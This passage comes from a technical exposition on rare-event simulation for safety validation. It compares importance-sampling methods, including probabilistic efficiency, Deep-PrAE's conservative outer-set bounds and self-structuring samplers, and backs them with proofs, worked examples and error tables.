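| z | Standard: error of the average | Standard: spread between repetitions | Safe: error of the average | Safe: spread between repetitions |
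|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% | 61% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 15% |

The standard method follows the pattern of the under-estimation theorem. Its repetitions agreed more closely as its error grew tenfold, so a tester who repeated the method to check it would have been falsely reassured. At z = 3, some repetitions presumably found the third region and others did not, which made the results vary. At z = 4.5, numerical integration of the test's formula shows that one isolated region holds a little under a quarter of μ. The 24% error is what one would expect if nearly all 50 repetitions missed that region.

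The safe version reduced the error to 8.4%, but its results varied more between repetitions. Both findings are consistent with a method that still loses the region in about a third of its runs, though averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

Doubling the number of components in the standard method from three to six raised its error at z = 4.5 to 31%. In another test, with four failure regions, the standard method was 3.7% off with two components and 58% off with four. The safe version was 1.5% off and needed about three rounds instead of seven to twelve.

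These gains on small problems are substantial, but they come without a guarantee. The heavy tail spreads the draws over more distances but not more directions, so it does little to reach a region in a direction that the components hardly cover. The tail has also nearly disappeared by the last round, which produces the estimate, whereas a defensive mixture keeps a broad component in the final proposal. Gao and Karniadakis could measure the error only because they already had the answer from naive Monte Carlo.

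### When a missed region does not matter

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that a tester does not always need to find every dominating point, though the under-estimation theorem might suggest otherwise. All four also worked on that theorem. They reason that a small variance is enough for an accurate estimate but not necessary. A missed region can make the variance very large through an event too rare to occur in any realistic experiment, but the estimate is still good if the region holds almost none of μ.

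The two-sided Gaussian illustrates the point. Keep the upper region at 4 and the proposal N(4, 1), and move the lower region outwards:

| Lower region begins at | Variance ratio | Typical estimate is too low by |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.9 × 10¹² | 98% |
| −4 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| −5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9% |
| −6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.003% |

High variance would rule out the proposal in all four cases, but in the last two the typical estimate is accurate enough for any practical purpose. The worst estimate has the smallest variance ratio in the table.

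Bai and colleagues therefore propose a criterion called probabilistic efficiency, which measures accuracy directly. For a given ε, let δ be the smallest fraction such that the estimate is within δμ of μ with probability at least 1 − ε. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if δ can be made to approach zero as failures become rarer, with a number of runs that grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. It is weakly efficient if δ only stays below some limit smaller than 1.

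To show when this holds, they split S into a main part and a remainder. Strong efficiency follows from three conditions:

- The remainder's share of μ tends to zero.
- The proposal is efficient, in the older sense, for the main part.
- The number of runs times the chance that a single draw lands in the remainder also tends to zero.

The estimate then differs from μ by at most the ordinary sampling error for the main part plus the remainder's share. Under the usual large deviations assumptions, with finitely many dominating points, a single shift to the most likely failure meets all three conditions if no other failure is equally likely. The third condition is unusual because it sets a maximum number of runs. With too many runs, one may land in the remainder and ruin the estimate with its huge weight.

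Their experiments support the claim. In one, a ten-step random walk fails if its running total ever reaches a given level, and each step has its own dominating point. μ was about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. A proposal with only the most likely point gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ after 10,000 runs, and one with all ten points gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with an interval twice as wide. But the single-point proposal's nominal 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow, and contained the reference value about 90% of the time.

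In the other main experiment, Bai and colleagues added random noise to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a small neural network would misread it. A computer took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and there may be many more. The estimate was nearly the same whether the proposal used one point or 41, and it agreed with naive Monte Carlo wherever that was feasible.

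The other points were not negligible, since failures on the near side of the plane through the most likely point made up about a fifth of μ. But about 90 in 10,000 draws from the single-point proposal landed among these failures, which was enough to estimate their contribution. A proposal can therefore omit a component at a dominating point if its draws still reach the failures there. In the earlier example, the draws did not reach the failures at −3.

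### Whether a tester can know which regions matter

Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the older ones, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible, and call for new diagnostics to detect under-estimation. In one of their own examples, failures begin at 4 and −4.04 standard deviations. Under the theory, a shift to 4 counts as strongly efficient because the region beyond −4.04 becomes negligible in the limit. At this distance it is not negligible, and 1,000 runs will almost certainly give an estimate 46% too low. They concede that in such cases it is hard to tell whether a point can safely be dropped.

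They find the under-estimate acceptable because it has the right order of magnitude, which may be reasonable for an estimate but not for an upper bound. Weak efficiency is particularly unsuitable for safety claims, since an estimator that always returned 1% of μ would satisfy it with δ = 0.99. In a two-sided version of the random walk, a proposal with one of the two most likely points is weakly efficient. It gave an estimate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 7%, while a proposal with all the points gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁷.

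The criterion also assumes that the proposal covers the most likely failure. This assumption fails in the example at 4 and −3, where the search found a less likely failure. For the random walk, Bai and colleagues could compute every dominating point from a formula. For the digits, they checked the estimates against ten billion naive runs, which is feasible for a small network but not for a slow driving simulator.

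When an exact search finds dominating points in order of likelihood, every failure it has not yet covered must be at least as far from the mean as the last point found. With one or two inputs, this can show that the remaining failures have negligible probability, but with 784 inputs it shows almost nothing. The most likely misreading of the digit lies four to five standard deviations from the original image, while a typical noise vector is about 28 standard deviations long, so nearly all of the probability lies further out than the failures already found. To justify ignoring the remaining failures, the tester needs an upper bound on their probability, which runs that never reach them cannot provide.

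## Estimating a larger set that contains every failure

Arief and colleagues developed Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) to guard against undiscovered failures. It counts every input as a failure unless the test results show that the input is safe. The inputs counted as failures form an outer set that contains the whole failure set S, and the tester estimates the probability of this larger set by importance sampling. An unexplored region therefore raises the estimate, whereas an ordinary proposal could miss the region.

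The system in the earlier example fails when a standard normal input is at least 4 or at most −3, so μ is 1.38 × 10⁻³. Suppose the tester has safe runs at −2.8 and 3.7 and knows that moving a failing input further from zero never makes it safe. Then every input between −2.8 and 3.7 must be safe. The outer set consists of the inputs below −2.8, which have probability 2.56 × 10⁻³, and those above 3.7, which have probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 2.66 × 10⁻³, so the conservativeness ratio c is about 1.9.

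In the previous section, a tester who had found only the failures above 4 got an estimate 44 times too low, with a tiny reported error. If the same tester builds an outer set but has no safe runs below zero, the whole negative half-line counts as failing and the estimate is just over 0.5. That estimate is useless as a measure of risk, but nobody would mistake it for a good result, and the tester can see where to run the simulator next.

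### The relaxed efficiency certificate

An ordinary efficiency certificate limits errors in both directions. Arief and colleagues keep only the half that matters for an upper bound. An estimate μ̂ has a relaxed efficiency certificate if, for any given ε and δ between 0 and 1,

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ

with a number of runs that grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, for example, at most one estimate in twenty falls more than 10% below μ. There is no limit on how far an estimate may lie above μ.

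An estimator provides this certificate if its mean is at least μ and its variance ratio is small. To prove this, let μ̂ be the average of n independent outputs Z, each with mean ν and variance ratio V = Var(Z)/ν².

1. Since μ ≤ ν, an estimate below (1 − ε)μ is also below (1 − ε)ν. It therefore lies more than εν below its own mean.
2. The variance of μ̂ is Vν²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a deviation of at least εν is at most (Vν²/n)/(εν)² = V/(nε²).
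3. This is at most δ if n ≥ V/(δε²).
4. If V grows polynomially in log(1/ν), so does the required n. Since ν ≥ μ, log(1/ν) is no larger than log(1/μ), and n grows at most polynomially in log(1/μ).

The upward bias matters in step 1. If ν were half of μ, even a perfectly precise estimator of ν would return half of μ, and more runs would not correct the error.

In Deep-PrAE, the outer set depends on earlier test results, so ν varies with them. The proof still works because, whatever those results were, the later draws give an estimate below (1 − ε)μ with probability at most δ. The overall probability is therefore also at most δ. This requires the outer set to always contain S. If it misses part of S with probability β, the chance of an estimate below (1 − ε)μ can rise to δ + β.

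An estimator that always returns 1 has a relaxed certificate without any runs. The certificate therefore protects only against underestimating the failure probability. The usefulness of the estimate depends on c, which the next section covers.

### Safe boxes and the safe hull

Safe runs alone cannot rule out failures at untested inputs, so the tester needs an assumption that extends each result to other inputs. Arief and colleagues assume orthogonal monotonicity. In its simplest form, all failures have non-negative coordinates, and if an input x fails, so does every input at least as large as x in every coordinate. If small values of a coordinate are dangerous, as with the gap to the car ahead, the tester reverses its sign.

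Suppose x is safe and y lies between the origin and x in every coordinate. If y failed, x would fail too, because x is at least as extreme. So one safe run at x shows that the whole box with opposite corners at the origin and x is safe. The union of these boxes over all safe runs is the safe hull H, and the region outside H is an outer set.

No smaller set would be guaranteed to contain S. For any input z outside the hull, there could be a system that fails at z and at every input at least as extreme as z or an observed failure. This system is orthogonally monotone. It agrees with all the test results because no safe run is at least as extreme as z. The tester cannot exclude this system, so z has to stay in the outer set.

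If both signs of an input can be dangerous, as in the example with −2.8 and 3.7, the tester applies the same reasoning separately to each combination of signs. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations. If the inputs are independent standard normals, each of these combinations has a probability of about one in a million, and each one without a safe run adds that whole amount to ν. The method therefore suits problems in which engineers know beforehand which direction is dangerous for each input.

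### Why the hull alone is a poor starting point

The tester could apply importance sampling directly to the set outside the hull, an approach that Arief and colleagues call the lazy learner. But this outer set can have more dominating points than the failure set. Suppose a system with two standard normal inputs fails when their sum is at least 5.7 (leaving aside failures with a negative input). Its failure set has a single dominating point, (2.85, 2.85). Three safe runs at (1, 4), (3, 2.5) and (4.5, 0.5) give a staircase-shaped hull, and the outer set has four corners facing the origin, at (0, 4), (1, 2.5), (3, 0.5) and (4.5, 0). Two of them, (1, 2.5) and (3, 0.5), are dominating points, so the proposal needs two components instead of one.

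More safe runs bring the staircase closer to the true boundary but can also add corners. Each coordinate of a corner is either zero or equal to that coordinate of some safe run, so the number of candidate corners grows rapidly with the number of inputs. With 1,000 safe runs and 10 inputs, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Most of them are not corners, and not every corner is a dominating point, but searching through them quickly becomes impractical. A large mixture also loosens the cap on the weights.

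### Training a classifier and moving its threshold

Deep-PrAE replaces the staircase with a smoother boundary that a neural network learns from the labelled runs. The network computes a score ĝ(x) and classifies x as failing if ĝ(x) is at least a threshold κ. It uses ReLU units, which output max(a, 0) for an input a, so ĝ is piecewise linear.

Training alone gives no guarantee. A network that classifies every test run correctly may still call a failing input safe if that input lies between the runs. The tester therefore lowers κ, which enlarges the region that the network classifies as failing, until all of the network's safe region lies inside the hull. The final threshold κ̂ is the largest one for which this holds, and it equals the minimum of ĝ over all inputs outside the hull. It follows that

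S ⊂ {x outside H} ⊂ {x with ĝ(x) ≥ κ̂}.

The first inclusion follows from monotonicity and the second from the choice of κ̂. Neither requires an accurate network. A badly trained network needs a much lower threshold, which makes the bound loose but still valid.

The network's region is usually larger than the set outside the hull because a single threshold sets the whole boundary. In the two-sided example, a network might give the same score to −2.8 and 3.5. When its safe region has shrunk to −2.8 on the left, it ends at 3.5 on the right, although inputs up to 3.7 had tested safe. The outer probability is then 2.79 × 10⁻³ instead of 2.66 × 10⁻³, and c is 2.0. The bound is slightly looser, but in problems with many inputs the network's boundary has far fewer corners than the hull's.

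To find κ̂ exactly, the tester must minimise ĝ outside the hull. Arief and colleagues formulate this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. An input is outside the hull if, for every safe run, it exceeds that run in at least one coordinate. A yes-or-no variable for each run and coordinate can express this condition, so 10,000 safe runs with 20 coordinates each would need up to 200,000 such variables. Evaluating ĝ at a large random sample of points outside the hull is much quicker, but it can miss the lowest score. The threshold would then be too high, and the second inclusion would no longer hold.

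A ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any ray from the origin. If its score keeps falling along one of these rays, the score has no finite minimum. The tester can restrict the problem to a large box and count every input outside it as a failure. For twenty standard normal inputs where only large positive values are dangerous, a box reaching eight standard deviations adds about 10⁻¹⁴ to the bound.

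### Finding the dominating points one at a time

The tester now has a failure region with a known formula and can compute its dominating points. For inputs with mean zero and unit variance, the search goes as follows:

1. Find the point with the smallest ½‖x‖² among all x with ĝ(x) ≥ κ̂. This is a₁, the most likely point of the outer set.
2. Add the constraint a₁·(x − a₁) < 0, which removes every input on or beyond the plane through a₁, and solve the problem again to find a₂.
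3. Add the corresponding constraint for each new point and continue until no input satisfies all the constraints.

The objective is quadratic and the constraints from earlier points are linear. Only ĝ needs special treatment, because a ReLU unit has a kink at zero. Let a be the input of one unit and z its output, and suppose that a always lies between −M and M. With a variable b that can be only 0 or 1, the relation z = max(a, 0) is equivalent to four linear constraints:

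- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ M·b
- z ≤ a + M(1 − b)

If b is 1, the constraints force z to equal a, which is possible only when a is at least zero. If b is 0, they force z to be zero, which is possible only when a is at most zero. The network needs one variable like b for each unit, and a standard solver can find the true minimum. Gradient descent would be faster but might stop at a local minimum and miss a more likely point.

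Numerical solvers do not handle strict inequalities, so the tester replaces "< 0" with "≤ −t" for a small tolerance t. This can leave a thin strip of the outer set on the near side of every plane. The weights there exceed the usual cap by at most a factor of exp(t), which hardly affects the variance.

The search always ends, because the network divides the input space into finitely many pieces and each piece contributes at most one dominating point. Since ĝ is linear on each piece, the part of the outer set in that piece is convex, and it stays convex after earlier planes remove some of it. When the search finds a point in a piece, that point is the closest to the origin of everything that remains there. By the argument that made one shift enough for a convex failure set, all of what remains lies on or beyond the new plane, so the search finds no more points in that piece.

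A finite search can still be very long, as it was for the handwritten-digit network in the previous section. A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of the variables b, and the solver may have to examine many of them before it can prove it has found the minimum.

### Sampling without the simulator

Once the search is complete, the tester draws n₂ inputs from a mixture with a Gaussian centred at each dominating point and averages their weights over the learned set:

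ν̂ = (1/n₂) × the sum of L(Xᵢ) over all draws with ĝ(Xᵢ) ≥ κ̂.

Arief and colleagues prove that ν̂ has a relaxed efficiency certificate for Gaussian inputs if S is orthogonally monotone and the outer set satisfies the geometric conditions of their earlier efficiency theorem. The number of simulator runs used to build the outer set can stay constant as failures become rarer, because the certificate allows any amount of overstatement.

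In the two-sided example, suppose the network's boundary coincides with the safe runs at −2.8 and 3.7. An equal mixture of N(−2.8, 1) and N(3.7, 1) has a variance ratio of 6.7, so about 670 draws give a relative error of 10%, measured against the outer probability ν. The condition n ≥ V/(δε²) requires 13,400 draws to guarantee that at most 5% of estimates fall more than 10% below μ.

These draws take little compute because calculating ν̂ requires running only the classifier, not the simulator. At the truck planner's 47 seconds a run, 10,000 simulator runs would take more than five days, while a small network can evaluate millions of inputs in seconds. The tester can therefore draw enough samples to make the sampling error in ν̂ negligible, even when simulator time is scarce.

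For the same reason, the sampling stage cannot expose a mistake in the outer set. If the classifier marks an input as safe but the simulator would fail there, drawing more samples only makes the estimate converge to the probability of the wrong set. All evidence about the real system comes from the labelled runs and the assumption of monotonicity.

The labelled runs do not have to follow the environment distribution p, because the inclusion argument depends only on whether each run failed. The tester can use runs from the cross-entropy method, multilevel splitting or an engineer's list of awkward scenarios, even if the search missed part of S. Arief and colleagues describe Deep-PrAE as a way to convert black-box samplers that may lack guarantees into one with a relaxed certificate. Safe runs close to the failure boundary are especially valuable because they rule out the largest boxes.

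### An inner set and a lower bound

Failing runs similarly give a lower bound. If x fails, every input at least as extreme as x fails too. The union of these regions over all failing runs is an inner set contained in S, so its probability is at most μ. Arief and colleagues again use a learned boundary. They raise the network's threshold until everything it classifies as failing lies in the inner set, then find the dominating points and sample as before.

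Suppose the two-sided system also has failing runs at −3.3 and 4.2. The inner set then contains the inputs at or below −3.3 and those at or above 4.2, and its probability is 4.97 × 10⁻⁴. With the bound from the outer set, μ lies between 4.97 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.66 × 10⁻³. A tester who does not know μ cannot compute c, but c is at most the ratio of these two bounds, about 5.4. If this is too loose, new runs between −3.3 and −2.8 would help most, because almost all of the gap comes from there. Each new run there either extends the safe hull or enlarges the inner set.

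### When monotonicity fails

Arief and colleagues regard orthogonal monotonicity as a common property of rare-event problems. It allows complicated failure boundaries, and it is plausible for inputs such as closing speed or the size of a measurement error. But it can be false even for a simple system. Suppose a system fails when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 4, where x₁ might be the speed of the car behind and x₂ that of the car in front, both measured above their normal values. The input (5, 0) fails, while (5, 5) is safe. After a safe run at (5, 5), the method would treat the whole box up to that point as safe, including (5, 0). The outer set would then exclude real failures, and its probability could be lower than μ.

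In this case a change of coordinates solves the problem, because the system is monotone in x₁ − x₂. Driving inputs that form a sequence over time are harder to handle. In the car-following study by Zhao and colleagues, crashes often began with the lead car speeding up, so stronger braking at the start might have prevented them. The dangerous direction of an early input therefore depends on when the crash occurs, and no single choice of signs works for all crashes.

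Test results refute monotonicity if they include a safe run that is at least as extreme as a failing run in every coordinate. A tester can check all pairs of runs for this without using the simulator again, but the check has little power when there are many coordinates. For two random inputs with 20 independent coordinates, the chance that one is at least as extreme as the other in all of them is about two in a million. A set of 10,000 runs forms about 50 million pairs, but only about 95 would be comparable, and a comparable pair can refute monotonicity only if one run failed and the other did not.

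The tester could also look for failures inside the hull by drawing new inputs from p. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of failures there without assuming monotonicity. But getting a low enough limit takes as many simulator runs as naive Monte Carlo. Engineers therefore have to justify monotonicity from their knowledge of the system.

### Labels, input distribution and search

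The hull also relies on every safe label being correct. This is a problem if the simulator has randomness outside X, such as sensor noise, because the same input may then pass once and fail the next time. A single chance pass can push the estimate well below μ, since the most extreme safe runs determine the hull. If the two-sided system passed by chance at −4, the outer set would shrink to the inputs below −4 and above 3.7, which have a total probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of μ.

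With one input, a failing run at −3.3 would contradict this safe label, but with many inputs the tester would probably have no comparable pair to reveal the error. One remedy is to make each run repeatable by including all the random numbers in X. This adds inputs, though, and there may be no reason to expect the system to be monotone in them. Repeating each safe run several times reduces the risk but does not remove it.

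Whether the outer set contains S does not depend on the environment distribution p, so a safe hull remains valid if the tester later adopts a new model of traffic or sensor noise. But the probability of the outer set depends on p, so if p makes extreme inputs ten times too rare, the upper bound may be about ten times too low, however carefully the tester constructed the set.

The efficiency proof also requires light-tailed inputs. For a heavy-tailed input such as a Pareto variable, the outer set still contains S, but the tester needs another way to estimate the outer set's probability.

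An incomplete search for dominating points has a similar effect. If the solver runs out of time, ν̂ is still unbiased for the outer probability ν, so its mean is still at least μ. But the proposal may have missed an important part of the outer set, which can cause the silent under-estimation described in the previous section. A typical estimate may then be far below ν and even below μ, so the relaxed certificate requires a completed search.

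Naive Monte Carlo on the classifier avoids both problems when ν is not too small. It needs no dominating points and works for any p from which the tester can draw. Even when ν is 10⁻⁸, a relative error of 10% requires ten billion draws, which take less than three hours at a million network evaluations a second. Finding the dominating points is necessary only when the probability is much smaller or the network is much slower.

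### A different assumption about the system

Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers*, avoid both the classifier and the search for dominating points. Their method assumes that failures at a very high threshold look like enlarged copies of failures at a lower one. In one illustration, they use a small ReLU network as the risk score and compare events with probabilities of about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵·⁵. After rescaling, the failing inputs concentrate in similar places. The tester can therefore use the more common events to learn where the rarer ones will occur.

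They write L(x) for the risk score (elsewhere in this text, L denotes a weight), and the system fails when L(x) reaches u. They require that, for some fixed power p > 0, L(n·x)/nᵖ approaches a limit L\*(x) as n grows, and that L\*(x) is positive for some x. Far from the origin, multiplying all inputs by 10 therefore multiplies the score by about 10ᵖ. Many models have this property, including piecewise linear and quadratic functions, the optimal values of many planning problems, and ReLU networks.

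The sampler draws X from the original environment distribution and stretches it. It multiplies coordinate i by (u/l)^κᵢ, where l is a threshold much lower than u and

κᵢ = log(1 + |xᵢ|) / (p · the largest log(1 + |xⱼ|) over all coordinates j).

The largest coordinate gets the exponent 1/p, and smaller ones get smaller exponents. The simulator then runs on the stretched input. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by the ratio of the density at the stretched input to the density at the original one, times the factor by which the transformation expands the space around that point. The resulting estimate of μ is unbiased.

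With one input, all this amounts to widening the distribution. The two-sided system fits the method if its score is the larger of x and −4x/3, and u is 4. If l is 1, every draw becomes four times as large, so the proposal is N(0, 16). It reaches both failure regions without any information about where they are. Its variance ratio is about 21, and 2,100 simulator runs give a relative error of 10%. (Their general theorem places all failures among inputs with non-negative coordinates, but with one input the stretching works equally well on both sides.)

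Deo and Murthy prove that the number of runs needed grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ if l grows slowly with u and the input distribution has sufficiently regular tails. Heavy-tailed distributions and dependent inputs can meet the tail condition. The tester only has to choose l, for example by cross-validation, and doesn't need gradients or internal details of the system.

Orthogonal monotonicity and Deo and Murthy's condition cover different systems. For non-negative inputs, the score x₁ − x₂ satisfies Deo and Murthy's condition exactly, although its failure set is not orthogonally monotone. A score that measures how close two vehicles came may be monotone but violate their condition, because it stops rising once the distance reaches zero. Their condition also concerns a limit at infinity, so no finite set of runs can confirm or refute it.

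Deo and Murthy's method also differs in running the simulator for every draw, so greater precision takes more simulator time, but each run tests the real system. It estimates μ itself, with no upward bias. If the system has an isolated failure region unlike its more common failures, the stretched inputs may never reach it, and the estimate can be too low without warning.

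## What conservativeness costs in bias and saves in variance

As the number of draws grows, Deep-PrAE's estimate ν̂ converges to the probability of the outer set, ν, which is c times the failure probability μ. When ν̂ is used to estimate μ, its error therefore includes the gap between ν and μ as well as sampling error.

### Two sources of error

For a given outer set, the mean squared error of ν̂ is the average of (ν̂ − μ)² over many repetitions of the sampling stage. The difference ν̂ − μ is the sum of ν̂ − ν, which has mean zero, and ν − μ, which is constant. Squaring and averaging removes the cross term and leaves

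mean squared error = (ν − μ)² + variance of ν̂.

Let V be the variance ratio for the outer set and n the number of second-stage draws. Since ν = cμ and the variance of ν̂ is Vν²/n,

mean squared error = (c − 1)²μ² + c²μ²V/n.

More draws shrink only the second term. The first term depends only on the outer set, so it shrinks only when new simulator runs rule out more inputs.

In the two-sided example with safe runs at −2.8 and 3.7, c is 1.93 and V is 6.7. The table shows each part of the error as a percentage of μ:

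| Draws | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 93% | 61% | 111% |
| 670 | 93% | 19% | 95% |
| 6,700 | 93% | 6% | 93% |
| 67,000 | 93% | 2% | 93% |

The two terms are equal at about 29 draws, and beyond a few hundred draws nearly all of the error is bias. Even 67,000 draws cannot reduce that bias, but one more simulator run can. A safe run at −2.9 would move the edge of the outer set from −2.8 to −2.9, lower c to 1.43 and cut the bias from 93% to 43%.

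*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a version of Deep-PrAE that collects runs near the failure boundary in batches. After each batch, the tester learns a provisional outer set, finds its dominating points and places the next batch around them. In a driving test, this version cut the bound by about half but roughly doubled the computation time.

### Counting only true failures

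The tester can also remove the bias by keeping the same proposal, running the simulator on each draw inside the outer set, and counting a draw's weight only if the system fails. Draws outside the outer set are known to be safe, so they need no simulation.

The looseness of the outer set affects the variance. For a single draw, let Z be the upper-bound estimator's output, which is the draw's weight if it lands in the outer set and zero otherwise. Let Z′ be the unbiased variant's output, which is the weight if the draw is a true failure and zero otherwise.

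1. Every failure lies in the outer set, so Z′ is never larger than Z.
2. The mean of Z′² is therefore at most the mean of Z², which is (1 + V)ν².
3. Since ν = cμ, dividing by μ² gives (mean of Z′²)/μ² ≤ c²(1 + V).

The second-moment ratio of the unbiased variant is thus at most c² times that of the upper-bound estimator. With c = 10, the unbiased variant could need about a hundred times as many draws to reach the same relative error.

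The factor c² is a worst case. If the proposal is perfect for the outer set, every draw has weight ν and a fraction 1/c of the draws are true failures, so the ratio grows by a factor of c. It can also grow by much less than c. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input is at least 4, but the tester has safe runs only up to 3. Then c is 43, and the upper-bound estimate stays 43 times too high no matter how many draws the tester makes. The unbiased variant, with the same proposal N(3, 1), needs about 930 draws for a relative error of 10%, and only half of them need a simulator run. Shifting the proposal to 4, the best single shift, reduces the number of draws needed to 450.

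A loose outer set can waste more draws when there are more inputs. Suppose there are ten independent inputs and only the first causes a failure when it reaches 4, but the tester cannot rule out that each of the others does too. The outer set then has ten equally likely parts, so c is about 10. The upper-bound estimator needs 450 draws for a relative error of 10%, while the unbiased variant needs about 5,400 because nine of its ten mixture components sample harmless regions.

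These comparisons slightly favour the upper bound, because each relative error is measured against the estimator's own mean. A 10% error around ν is a 10c% error relative to μ. The more practical advantage is that the upper-bound estimator needs no simulator runs in the second stage.

In the two-sided example, the unbiased variant with ten draws has a lower mean squared error than the upper-bound estimator with unlimited draws. But mean squared error penalises understatement and overstatement equally, and a safety case should penalise understatement more. With ten draws, the unbiased variant has about a 9% chance of finding no failure at or below −3, in which case its estimate is far below μ.

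Arief and colleagues include the unbiased variant in their experiments and note that it lacks an efficiency certificate. The c² inequality shows that the missing condition is a limit on c. If c grew only polynomially in log(1/μ), a valid outer set with an efficient proposal would give the unbiased variant an ordinary certificate.

*Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, by Arief, Cen and colleagues, uses the same approach, called Deep Importance Sampling (Deep IS), but leaves the classifier's threshold where training put it and assumes that the learned region approximates S. Some failures may then lie outside that region, so the inequality no longer holds and a missed region can again cause silent under-estimation. Arief, Cen and colleagues acknowledge that Deep IS's guarantee of correctness is much weaker than Deep-PrAE's.

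### Correcting the bound with a second factor

Structural engineers faced the same problem earlier. In *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) replace a computationally demanding model with a kriging surrogate, a statistical interpolation that gives each untested input a probability of failing. They call the average of these probabilities over p the augmented failure probability, and multiply it by a correction factor estimated from runs of the original model. This removes the bias even if the surrogate is inaccurate.

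The augmented probability is not an upper bound, since the surrogate can err in either direction. For an outer set, though, the correction factor is exactly 1/c, the chance that an input drawn from p within the set is a true failure. The tester can estimate this factor by simulating such inputs and taking the fraction that fail. The variance ratio of this count is c − 1, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100(c − 1) simulator runs, or 93 in the two-sided example and 900 in the example with ten inputs. When c is close to 1, very few runs turn the upper bound into an accurate estimate.

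How much computation to put into the surrogate depends on which estimate the tester wants. Alsup and Peherstorfer (2020), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, study importance sampling that uses a surrogate to build the proposal and the original model to compute the estimate. The best surrogates in their examples were less accurate than engineers usually require, and using them made the computation up to ten times faster, because extra runs of the original model can compensate for a poor proposal. An upper-bound estimator has no such way to compensate for a rough outer set, so saving computation on that set is counterproductive unless the tester also plans to correct it.

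### What controls the size of the outer set

Arief and colleagues prove a theorem (their Theorem 4) that limits the false alarms, meaning safe inputs that the outer set counts as failures. It assumes that the tester draws the n labelled runs from a distribution q, whose density is bounded above and away from zero on a bounded region. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P_q(false alarm) ≤ (R\* + 2E) / h(κ\* − √d · Λ · t − D).

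The numerator measures how well the network learns:

- R\* is the lowest average loss that any network of the chosen design can reach. It is large if the network is too simple, which is under-fitting.
- E is the largest gap, over all such networks, between the average loss on the labelled runs and the true average loss. It is large if the design is too flexible for the number of runs, which is over-fitting.

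The denominator measures how far the tester has to lower the threshold. Here κ\* is the lowest score that the best network gives to a failing input, Λ limits how steeply that network's score can change, and D is the largest difference between its scores and the trained network's. The function h(κ) is a lower bound on the loss for a safe input with a score of at least κ.

Each false alarm adds at least h(κ̂) to the loss, where κ̂ is the final threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most the average loss divided by h(κ̂). The rest of the proof gives a lower bound on κ̂, which depends on the number of inputs d. With high probability, the safe hull contains every safe input that would stay safe if all its coordinates rose by t. Any input outside the hull is then within √d · t of a failure, so its score cannot be much below κ\*.

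Apart from constants and logarithms, t is proportional to n^(−1/d). If n runs are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube of side 1, each has a small cube of side n^(−1/d) to itself. With a million runs:

| Inputs | n^(−1/d) | Runs needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 4 million |
| 15 | 0.40 | 33 billion |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | about 10³¹⁴ |

One of the preprint's driving simulations has 15 inputs, and a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels. The constants make the problem worse. For a million uniform runs in a box and δ = 5%, t is 1.2% of the box's side with two inputs, but with eleven or more it exceeds the side, and the theorem no longer limits anything.

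Arief and colleagues prove a similar result for the hull without a network. The constant they state omits a factor of √d that appears in their proof, so the figures below come from a direct count. Raising one coordinate by t moves at most a fraction t/M of a box of side M across the failure boundary, so raising all d coordinates by t moves at most d·t/M. With a million uniform runs, false alarms fill at most 2.5% of the box with two inputs, 23% with three and 77% with four. With five or more inputs, the bound exceeds 100%.

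Even a small share of false alarms under q does not guarantee a small c, because c depends on how probable the false alarms are under p, relative to μ. Suppose p is standard normal, q is uniform from 0 to 8, and the outer set starts 0.1 below the true threshold. False alarms then make up 1.25% of q wherever the threshold lies. But c is 1.5 if the system fails at 4 and 1.8 if it fails at 6, since the normal density falls more steeply further out. The same margin therefore gives a larger c as failures become rarer. The theorem is also poorly suited to labelled runs from the cross-entropy method, which cluster around known failures and leave much of the region almost empty.

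### Whether the effect of dimension is real

Related results suggest that a crude proof is not the only reason the bound becomes useless in many dimensions. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies how well a function that increases in every coordinate can be estimated from observations on a grid. With d ≥ 2 inputs, the error of least squares falls at the rate n^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, and no method has a better worst-case rate. The rate improves if the function is constant on a few boxes, but with many inputs it improves only to about n^(−2/d). For 15 inputs and a million observations, n^(−1/d) is 0.40 and n^(−2/d) is 0.16.

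Choosing the test inputs at random helps only partly. *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions* (2018) shows that randomisation cannot improve the order of convergence for a fixed dimension d. It does slow the growth in the number of test inputs needed as d increases, but *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) finds that, at a fixed accuracy, this number still rises exponentially in roughly the square root of d. Both works allow errors in either direction, whereas an outer set must contain every failure.

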